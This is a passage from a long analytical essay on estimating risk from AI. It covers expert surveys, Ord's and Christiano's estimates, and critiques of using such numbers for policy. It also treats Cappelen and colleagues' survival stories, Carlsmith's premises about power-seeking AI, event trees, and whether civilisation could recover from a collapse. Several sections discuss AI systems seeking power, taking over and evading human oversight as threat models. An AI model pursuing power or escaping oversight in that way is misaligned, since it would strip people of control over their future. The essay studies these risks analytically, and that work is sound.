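In the second row, people asked about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI gave higher numbers than people asked about the same outcomes from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is one way AI advances could cause those outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Describing a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The means are also puzzling, because the same respondents averaged 9 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes but between 14 and 19 percent for extinction or disempowerment, although the first category seems broad enough to contain the second.

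Wording had a far larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues combined the respondents' answers into a forecast that gives high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2047. The corresponding year for "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2116, even though the two sound like nearly the same achievement. The researchers say they don't know what explains the gap, but mention that the second question came after several about particular jobs, which may have changed how respondents thought about it.

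Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger's team in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, since they are used to numbers. Those who had thought more about AI risk also tended to give higher figures. Still, AI researchers rarely deal with small probabilities, so their median of 5 percent could partly reflect that 5 percent feels like a small number.

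Another worry is that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the last page. More tellingly, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, so a surplus of people already worried about AI can't explain the median. The figure could still be inaccurate, and this agreement may even count against it, since these respondents had barely considered the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a separate objection from critics, who think the preoccupation with such speculative scenarios distracts society from present harms such as discrimination.

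The surveys almost entirely omit delay. Respondents estimating the date of high-level machine intelligence had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which excludes a collapse. Those judging its effects had to assume that it would exist, so they could not estimate how likely a ban was to delay it, or for how long. AI Impacts did ask what speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. About 35 percent chose a slower pace than the current one and 38 percent a faster one, but these answers don't show whether they expected progress to slow.

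### Later waves and newer panels

The extinction figures have been fairly stable. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances stayed at 5 percent, and the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. In the 2025 journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that on the five-outcome question, the median for "extremely bad" was also 5 percent in 2016, while the median for "extremely good" fell from 20 percent that year to 10 percent by 2022. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and its FAQ describes the results as "coming soon".

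The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a standing panel of experts on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the panel's median member expects AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". Effects of that size would make AI transformative or close to it, but the forecast doesn't settle which class of outcome would follow.

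The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress and, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, corrected the wording after readers objected. The answer is not the same as that probability, because an expert could give it while certain that progress would be ambiguous and that 23 percent of colleagues would call it rapid. Another expert could give the same answer because they thought rapid progress had a 23 percent chance and would be obvious to all.

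The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers an outcome closer to the stuck class. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian, leaving at least four authoritarian states among the ten largest economies by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, experts and superforecasters expect the number of authoritarian states in that group to stay about the same. An authoritarian government may later fall, so the forecast doesn't distinguish a permanent loss from a few bad decades.

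### Two individual estimates

Individuals can define their categories more carefully than a questionnaire allows. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and of one caused by AI with goals unlike ours at one in ten. Ord uses "existential catastrophe" much as Bostrom does, so the figures include both extinction and stuck futures but exclude recoverable collapses. He divides the total by cause and doesn't say how much of it is extinction.

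Ord also estimates the chance of success, which is less common. The book puts the chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to the best possible future at about one in two. This includes futures that get there after a delay. Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years is therefore about a third of all the existential risk humanity will ever face.

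Ord warns that the estimates for individual causes could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent for AI. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he thought that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw mixed developments in AI. Language models learn from human writing, which may make it easier to give them human values, but companies had begun to race one another.

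Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose forecasts came up earlier, separated the outcomes further in a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*. It gives these estimates:

- AI takes over: 22 percent.
- Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete: 20 percent, of which 11 points come from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as war or terrorism.
- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years: 46 percent. This is the 22 for takeover, the 9 for mass death from other causes, and another 15 for routes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

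So in half of the takeovers, most people don't die. Those 11 points and the 15 for other routes add up to a 26 percent chance that humanity survives in large numbers but permanently loses much of what it could have had. The remaining 20 points are an upper limit on the chance of extinction, since they cover outcomes in which most humans die, but not necessarily all.

Christiano's total probably counts some delay as extinction. It includes 9 points for mass death outside a takeover, but a war that kills 60 percent of people may leave survivors who rebuild and try again. If half of those 9 points were recoverable collapses with a 0.40 chance of eventual success, 1.8 points would move from failure to success. This correction is small next to Christiano's uncertainty, since he writes that his figures change from day to day and that a 50 percent might be 33 or 66 on another occasion.

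| Estimate | Figure | Class it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) | Extinction |
| Tournament, catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.1%, 12% | Extinction and survivable disasters |
| AI Impacts, extinction or disempowerment | 5% to 10% (medians) | Extinction and some stuck futures |
| Ord, existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% | Extinction and stuck futures |
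| Ord, humanity eventually fulfils its potential | 50% | Full success, including after a delay |
| Christiano, irreversible damage to the future | 46% | Extinction, stuck futures and perhaps some delay |

The closest comparison between Christiano's estimates and the superforecasters' is between his 11 percent for mass death in a takeover and their 2.1 percent for a catastrophe from AI. These differ by a factor of about five. Comparing his 46 percent with their 0.38 percent gives a factor of about 120, which overstates their disagreement about extinction. Even the closer pair does not match exactly, because Christiano's figure concerns the death of most people and covers a period that begins when the technology arrives.

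### Should such numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider how anyone could justify an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that past cases can't justify one, because there are no human extinctions to count, as Cosmos Institute also noted. There is also no theory for calculating the risk, as there is for calculating whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. That leaves personal judgement, which would deserve trust if the people making it had a record of getting similar questions right.

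Such a record is very hard to build for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 69 independent disasters whose true chance is one in a million. Probably none of them will happen, but even if the forecaster were right, there would be a 50 percent chance (0.99⁶⁹) of seeing none. It would take about 300 such forecasts to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Nobody can test 300 independent forecasts of human extinction, and the tournament's early results suggest that skill on ordinary questions isn't a good substitute for a record on extinction.

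The record forecasters do have on AI isn't encouraging. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance, and it arrived within three years of the tournament. Experts also disagree widely about other milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. These misses and disagreements suggest that forecasts of extinction could also be badly wrong, though they don't show in which direction.

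Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that closed laboratories because a panel's median estimate was 3 percent could not explain to the people affected why 3 percent was right and 0.38 percent was wrong.

AI Impacts says in its FAQ that policy choices rest on guesses anyway, the same reply made to Cosmos Institute's objection. It adds that many informed guesses may be better than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. But this shows only that a decision needs some estimate of the probabilities, not that a survey's median is a good one. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates that need more analysis. One way to do that analysis is to break the risk into steps that people can dispute one at a time.

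How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Let p be the probability of extinction from AI, r the fraction of that risk a measure would remove, and c its cost as a share of the value of the future. Leaving other effects aside, the measure is worthwhile if

p × r > c

If a measure removes a tenth of the risk but reduces the future's value by a thousandth, it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 1 percent. It therefore passes at the experts' estimate of 3 percent but not at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. If the loss were a hundred times smaller, the threshold would be 0.01 percent and both groups should support the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept measures with such small losses without settling on a number. Their objection is strongest when a policy involves a large loss and the case for it depends on which group's estimate is used.

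In Clancy's study of whether to speed up science, the answer can depend on whose forecasts are used. Faster science improves health and incomes, but may also let someone engineer a civilisation-ending pathogen sooner. Clancy estimates that the tournament experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that science should not be accelerated if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more to justify that conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute later found the two groups about equally accurate, which gives that preference little support.

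### Scenarios without odds

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, described five scenarios in detail without estimating how likely each one is. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. According to the centre's *The future of AI*, they differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and in whether one actor or many controls the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings.

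In Plateau, for instance, developers run short of good training data and AI agents remain unreliable. In one ending, a "bright winter", investors lose money while ordinary people get cheap and useful tools. In the other, a late breakthrough leads to powerful models that anyone can download, and criminals use them for a wave of automated hacking.

The Centre for Future Generations says it developed its five scenarios by starting with 25 factors and keeping nine, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. It treated each factor as true or false, which gave 512 combinations. It then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into ten storylines, and revised these with help from 20 outside experts. The scenarios include some numbers, such as how fast the computing power used in training grows, but no probabilities.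 The centre considered assigning probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the choices that could lead there.

The team still made judgements of probability when it decided what to leave out. It dismissed as unrealistic every combination with an arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, which alone removed a quarter of the 512 combinations. Other omissions had nothing to do with likelihood. For example, the team left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse was more relevant to policy. Giving each of the ten endings a 10 percent chance would therefore treat an editorial choice as a forecast.

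Declining to give odds also makes it harder to learn from events. In the Plateau scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026. If the centre had given that scenario a 60 percent chance, continued rapid progress would count against its judgement. If it had given 5 percent, the same progress would count in its favour. Without odds, readers can't use the outcome to judge the centre's forecasting skill.

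The scenarios do include chosen delay. One of the nine basic factors is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, to restrict AI models above some threshold. A policymaker can use this to work out who would enforce such an agreement and what might cause it to fail, without estimating how likely the agreement is. But both endings of Plateau stop in 2029, too early to tell whether the world is heading for full success, permanently stuck or only delayed.

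## Breaking the risk from AI into steps: survival stories and event trees

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) break the risk from AI into steps by asking how humanity might survive. Most other writers who divide the risk into steps list the ones that would lead to disaster.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

The argument they examine has two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, meaning capable enough to threaten humanity's survival; and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways for each to fail:

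- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

"Destroying" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which AI is so dominant that people can't make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a world where AI governs but people run their own private lives. Survival means lasting a few thousand years.

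That horizon makes every story harder to believe. For example, AI developers may run short of human-written training data, but this is a reason to expect slower progress over decades, not a barrier that lasts for millennia. A barrier to superintelligence alone would also not be enough, since millions of human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons could be dangerous too.

A ban would have to hold for just as long, even though every government and company could gain by breaking it. Accidents might create the political will for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents slowed reactor construction, but they concede that no such episode has held back a technology for a thousand years.

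An AI could be aligned without having perfect morals, for example if it were interested only in pure mathematics. But it would still need computers and electricity, which people also want, and it might resist attempts to control it. Harmless AI also might not stay the norm. If a powerful system left Earth and didn't interfere with anyone, its developers would go back to work on one they could use.

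In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that none of this establishes that powerful AI will enter into destructive conflict with humanity. The objection has some force, because competition for resources is common but rarely ends in extermination. Anyone who predicts extermination has to explain why AI systems wouldn't trade with people or leave them a share. A very large gap in power might explain it, since the stronger side would have little to gain from trade and little to fear from a fight.

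Even a small yearly risk that oversight fails adds up over time. If oversight has a one in a thousand chance of failing fatally each year, and the years are independent, humanity has only about a 5 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years. Suppose instead that oversight is equally likely to be perfect or to have a two in a thousand chance of failing fatally each year. The risk in the first year is the same as before, but the chance of lasting 3,000 years is now about 50 percent.

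### From stories to a probability

To estimate the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection and multiply their chances of failing:

P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here t is the probability of a technical plateau, c the probability of a ban if there is no technical plateau, a the probability of alignment if both plateaus fail, and o the probability of oversight if everything else fails. It is like tossing four weighted coins in turn, where the first head saves humanity and four tails destroy it. They work through the sum for several imaginary readers:

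| Reader | t | c | a | o | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

Disagreements compound quickly. The pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. (The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to survival, where the two differ only by a factor of about three. It also gives a range of 24 to 81 percent for a reader who puts each layer between 0.05 and 0.25; the lower figure should be 32.)

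Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the probability of destruction is significant, at least 5 percent or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance must still be at least 75 percent confident in alignment or oversight to get below 5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties with each story make such confidence hard to justify.

But a reader needs to be confident in only one layer to reach a low probability of destruction. If Svarc persuaded the pessimist to raise the probability of alignment from 10 to 90 percent and change nothing else, the probability of destruction would fall from 66 to about 7 percent. Arguing for a high probability therefore requires casting doubt on all four stories.

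### When protections fail together

The formula is correct even if the layers affect one another, as long as each probability takes the earlier failures into account. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island that two companies might send boats to. A storm that keeps the first company's boat in port will probably stop the second's too, so the calculation should use the chance that the second company sends a boat if the first doesn't.

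AI may have its own version of the storm. Suppose progress turns out to be either slow or fast, with equal probability. Slow progress would suggest that the scientific barriers are real, and would give governments time to agree on a ban and researchers time to work on alignment and oversight. Say that each layer has a 90 percent chance of working if progress is slow and a 10 percent chance if it is fast. Averaged over both cases, each layer works half the time, just as the moderate optimist believes. But the probability that all four fail is

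0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.33

This is about five times the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent. If there is no technical plateau, progress is probably fast, so the chance of a ban is only 18 percent. If the ban fails too, alignment has an 11 percent chance of succeeding, and if that also fails, oversight has a 10 percent chance. The correct inputs to the formula are therefore 0.50, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.10, and entering 0.50 four times gives an answer that is far too low.

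Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to the different stories are "structurally independent", but they acknowledge some overlap, because conflict between AI systems and humanity would undermine alignment and also make the systems harder to oversee. Anyone choosing a value for o should therefore assume that alignment has already failed.

### What kind of survival?

Survival can lead to very different futures. If AI hits a technical barrier that better science could overcome, the plateau is a delay if someone eventually overcomes it, and otherwise leaves civilisation stuck. If the laws of physics rule out extremely powerful AI, its benefits were never attainable, and a civilisation without it might still be a full success. A ban is a delay if people later lift it and try again, and otherwise leaves civilisation stuck.

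Alignment and oversight can each lead to full or partial success. Cappelen and colleagues count it as survival if AI takes over the Earth and keeps people in something like a wildlife refuge, or if a few people escape to Mars. Oversight could also succeed completely under a dictator's control. "Destruction" likewise combines extinction with some stuck futures and perhaps with collapses from which people recover after thousands of years.

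Working out the probability of each story changes how the imaginary readers look:

| Reader | Technical plateau | Ban | Survival alongside powerful AI | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 18% | 50% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 29% | 19% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 9% | 15% | 66% |

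The strong optimist is optimistic only about avoiding destruction, and gives a 90 percent chance that AI never becomes very powerful. The alignment fan gives a probability of destruction over two thousand times higher, but also a chance of surviving with the technology about fifty times higher (50 percent against 1 percent). Which of them is more optimistic overall depends on how much the technology would add to the value of the future.

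This also matters for policy, because measures that make one survival story more likely can make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. They want safety advocates to prepare to use an accident to secure a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

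Suppose there is no technical barrier and that a ban, alignment and oversight each have a 50 percent chance of working if the earlier protections fail. The probability of destruction is then 12.5 percent. Now suppose new safety tools raise the chance of successful oversight to 60 percent but, by preventing frightening accidents, lower the chance of a ban to 30 percent. The probability of destruction rises slightly, to 14 percent, but the chance of surviving alongside powerful AI rises from 37.5 to 56 percent.

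Whether the tools are worth having depends on what usually follows a ban. If only full success counted, and surviving with powerful AI always meant full success, the tools would be worth having unless bans had a better than 92 percent chance of eventually leading to full success. If only half of those surviving futures were full successes, the threshold would be 46 percent. A probability of destruction isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't include the value of a delay.

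### Carlsmith's chain

The best-known breakdown in the other direction, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), lists the steps to catastrophe. It considers AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them carry those plans out, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. The worry is that such systems would seek power over people because power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith divides this risk into six premises and estimates the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

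Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith reports their 2023 medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
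| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent in May 2022, so the table shows his earlier view. Even in 2021, using the lowest and highest values that seemed reasonable gave results from about 1 to 40 percent.

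The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. They thought dangerous systems were more likely, but that people would usually contain them. Part of the gap comes from the last premise, which concerns whether a future in which AI has permanently taken power could still be valuable. Carlsmith considers this largely a philosophical question. Replacing his 95 percent for this premise with their 40 percent would cut his overall estimate from 5 percent to about 2 percent, even if his predictions about events stayed the same.

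Carlsmith's final number covers extinction and the stuck futures in which AI holds power. The other 95 percent includes futures where the systems arrive late, in 2071. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the question should be whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not whether it has avoided catastrophe so far, and that Carlsmith's framing may lead people to underestimate the risk.

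### Why long chains give small numbers

Ten steps that each have an 80 percent chance give a total of only

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Multiplying the steps correctly gives 11 percent if each of the ten has an 80 percent chance once all the earlier ones have happened. The usual mistake is in the inputs. If the correct figure for each step is 95 percent, the total is 60 percent. If each step considered alone has an 80 percent chance, but all ten depend on a single underlying fact, so that either all of them happen or none do, the total is 80 percent.

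The standard example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's early estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about even odds at each, which multiply to less than 2 percent. But a candidate who had survived the first four stages would have shown unexpected strength, and would deserve better than even odds at the last two. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky says that a forecaster considering a late stage has to assume that every earlier stage succeeded.

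Carlsmith lists this among the possible biases in his estimate. He adds that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so extra premises tend to lower the total, and that catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent. He also rewrote it as an argument that things will go well. But he doubts that these checks remove much of the bias, because he was already used to the original numbers.

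The superforecasters provide a better test because they also estimated the probability of the whole argument directly. They put it at 1 percent, five times the product of their medians. The bias could explain this gap, but some of it may come from using medians. The median forecaster can be a different person for each premise, so the product of the medians needn't match anyone's own total. The superforecasters also gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. That question has a later date and fewer steps, so it's hard to tell which difference raised the number.

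### Why long lists give large ones

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite problem, in which listing many routes to disaster makes the total probability too high. Ten independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance that at least one happens. But a forecaster may be reluctant to write down anything below 10 percent. If each route deserves only 2 percent, the correct total is 18 percent. If each does deserve 10 percent, but all ten would occur only in the same tenth of possible futures, the total is 10 percent.

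In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) list five routes by which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. A state, an institution, an individual or an AI system could intend to kill everyone, or the deaths could happen without anyone intending them. Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity must block all five routes to survive, whereas only one of the four survival stories has to come true. Giving each route an independent 50 percent chance of being blocked results in a 97 percent chance of destruction, while giving each story an independent 50 percent chance of coming true results in a 6 percent chance.

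The two pictures differ partly because a layer of protection may not block every route. A technical plateau would block them all, because Cappelen and colleagues define it as ruling out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity. But alignment and oversight mainly address the goals of the AI systems themselves. An obedient system could still help a murderous government, and overseers might find nothing wrong with the system. So four layers offer less protection than the coin-tossing model suggests, unless the reader counts such misuse as a separate cause of destruction, which Cappelen and colleagues allow.

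Growiec and Prettner appeal to an "Anna Karenina principle": there is only one way to give AI the right goals and many ways to get them wrong. This suggests that nobody will succeed by accident. But we can infer little from the number of ways to fail about how likely people are to fail when they are trying to succeed. For example, the owner of a combination lock opens it routinely even though it has thousands of wrong settings.

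The starting assumption can also influence people's estimates. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues say that debates about AI normally take humanity's survival for granted and ask what might end it. They instead start from destruction and ask what might prevent it. A forecaster could try both approaches, and if the answers disagree, at least one set of probabilities is wrong.

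### Trees with more than one ending

An event tree can keep the different endings apart. Growiec and Prettner use four branching points. Transformative AI arrives within some chosen period with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the main decisions from humans with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals are misaligned with human flourishing with probability p₃. If its goals are aligned at first, it is unable to correct them later, when circumstances change or a mistake comes to light, with probability p₄. Doom follows from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong:

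p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner chose several sets of inputs as illustrations. Three of them give similar probabilities of doom but very different futures:

| Illustration | No transformative AI | AI without takeover | Cornucopia | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 0% | 70% | 11% | 20% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

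Someone who compared only the last column would miss a tenfold difference in the chance of cornucopia.

The tree has no branch for delay. "No transformative AI" covers both a civilisation that never develops it and one that develops it a year after the chosen period ends. "Doom" combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and the tree has no path for a war or accident that people recover from. Growiec and Prettner also leave out deliberate misuse, so their assumption that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover is too optimistic.

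Their best ending, Cornucopia, requires AI to take over, because human decisions would slow the economy down, and they expect the takeover to be irreversible. People flourish but can't interfere. Sienicki and Sienicki would probably call this permanent disempowerment, though an AI that kept revising its goals as human values changed might leave people some influence. Cappelen and colleagues would call it survival as long as people kept control of their own lives. A forecaster could therefore class the same future as a full success, a stuck future or simply "not doom", depending on whose breakdown they use.

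Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four results of a dangerous process involving AI: recoverable disruption or catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment, and extinction. Of these breakdowns, only theirs explicitly includes a collapse that ends in recovery. However, the results can overlap. A society might rebuild its industry after a collapse while AI systems still make all the important decisions.

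Because of this overlap, they warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each bad result. Suppose that after some disaster, humanity has a 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction, 80 percent of avoiding irreversible collapse and 70 percent of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying gives about a 50 percent chance of avoiding all three. But the true figure could be anywhere from 40 percent, if no two of them ever happen together, to 70 percent, if extinction and collapse occur only in futures that also involve disempowerment.

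For disasters on the scale of a whole civilisation, Sienicki and Sienicki instead write the existential risk as

P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent results once the catastrophe has happened. If a catastrophe has a 10 percent probability and Q is 0.6, this route contributes 4 percentage points of existential risk. They add a separate term for existential outcomes without any such catastrophe, such as people gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back. If that has a 5 percent probability, the total is 9 percent.

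Q is closely related to the value of a delay. Full success after a catastrophe requires avoiding all three permanent results, so its probability can't be higher than Q, though it may be much lower if the survivors rebuild a mediocre world. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate Q, and point out that it can't be inferred from the death toll alone. Two catastrophes could do equal initial damage but have very different values of Q if one left survivors with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild and the other permanently destroyed both.

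## Whether civilisation would recover from a collapse

A collapse counts as a delay only if people rebuild and get another attempt at the transition. If the survivors die out within a few decades, it counts as extinction. If their descendants live by subsistence farming until a natural disaster kills them, it counts as what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. Around 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated the chances of each of these two outcomes.

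### Surviving the first decades

Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) judges how likely each of three catastrophes is to end in extinction within about a generation.

| Deaths | Example | Survivors at first | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A pandemic that leaves roads and power lines intact | 4 billion | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
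| 90% | A nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter | 800 million | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | A war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | "Fairly unlikely" |

If the first catastrophe did bring down civilisation, which Rodriguez doubts, the food in shops and warehouses would feed billions of survivors for a year at most. She expects fighting over it to leave 10 to 100 million people alive. The remaining food might last them from a year to more than a decade, a "grace period" in which they could learn to farm, fish and hunt. Many would already know how to farm, since one or two billion people today are subsistence farmers.

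Humanity could repopulate the Earth from as few as 100 to 1,000 people, so extinction requires almost every group of survivors to die out. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is then 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors instead live in 80 groups of 100,000, with the same odds for each group, the chance is about 45 percent.

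Those figures depend heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 5 percent chance of a shock that kills every group, such as a disease that travels with refugees, the risk of extinction is at least 5 percent however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges this and is more worried about cases where all the survivors live in one small habitable region, such as part of Australia. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction, fewer than 5,000 people, is just below that range.

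### Rebuilding industry

In a second study, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) considers the survivors' descendants. She drafted it between October 2019 and April 2020, and later posted it with "outdated research" in the title and a warning that parts were probably wrong. She pessimistically assumes that people lose both industry and farming and go back to hunting and gathering.

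Farming would probably return quickly. People invented it independently in several regions within about 5,000 years of one another, after the last ice age gave way to a stable climate. This suggests inventing it doesn't take rare luck. Survivors would also have a head start, because seed vaults hold crops that took earlier farmers many generations to domesticate.

Industry's return is harder to be confident about because industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. A forum post, *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, discusses a talk by a researcher named Jebari, who takes this as a reason for doubt. The post replies that industry spread too fast for anyone else to invent it independently. Other societies might otherwise have industrialised on their own a few centuries later. Rodriguez adds that some historians think the Roman Empire and Song dynasty China came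 close. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention, though we can't tell from one example how rare it was.

Rodriguez therefore uses two estimates. In the first, a farming society takes 10,000 years on average to industrialise. In the second, Britain was very lucky and the average is 90,000 years. She then divides both by 3 to 90 to account for the advantages that survivors would have over the first farmers. This gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic guess of 1,000 to 33,000.

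The speed-up is the product of several guesses:

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover tools and materials, less the resources already spent | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Knowledge in books and ruins | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Hostility to technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 |

Most of the estimated speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls that guess very speculative. Without that guess, the range is about 0.5 to 9 times the speed of the first industrialisation, so rebuilding could take nearly twice as long.

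To turn these times into probabilities, Rodriguez asks whether industry would return before a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, wiped humanity out. If recovery takes T years on average, natural extinction takes E years on average, and each has a constant chance of happening every year, then

P(recovery comes first) = E / (E + T)

This formula closely reproduces the probabilities of recovery in her grid:

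| Average time to natural extinction | Everything takes as long as before (about 300,000 years) | Farming returns quickly, industry takes as long as before | Best guess | Pessimistic guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 years | 4.5% | 58% | 81–99% | 32–93% |
| 870,000 years | 74% | 99% | 99.6–99.99% | 97–99.9% |
| About 1 billion years (end of the biosphere) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

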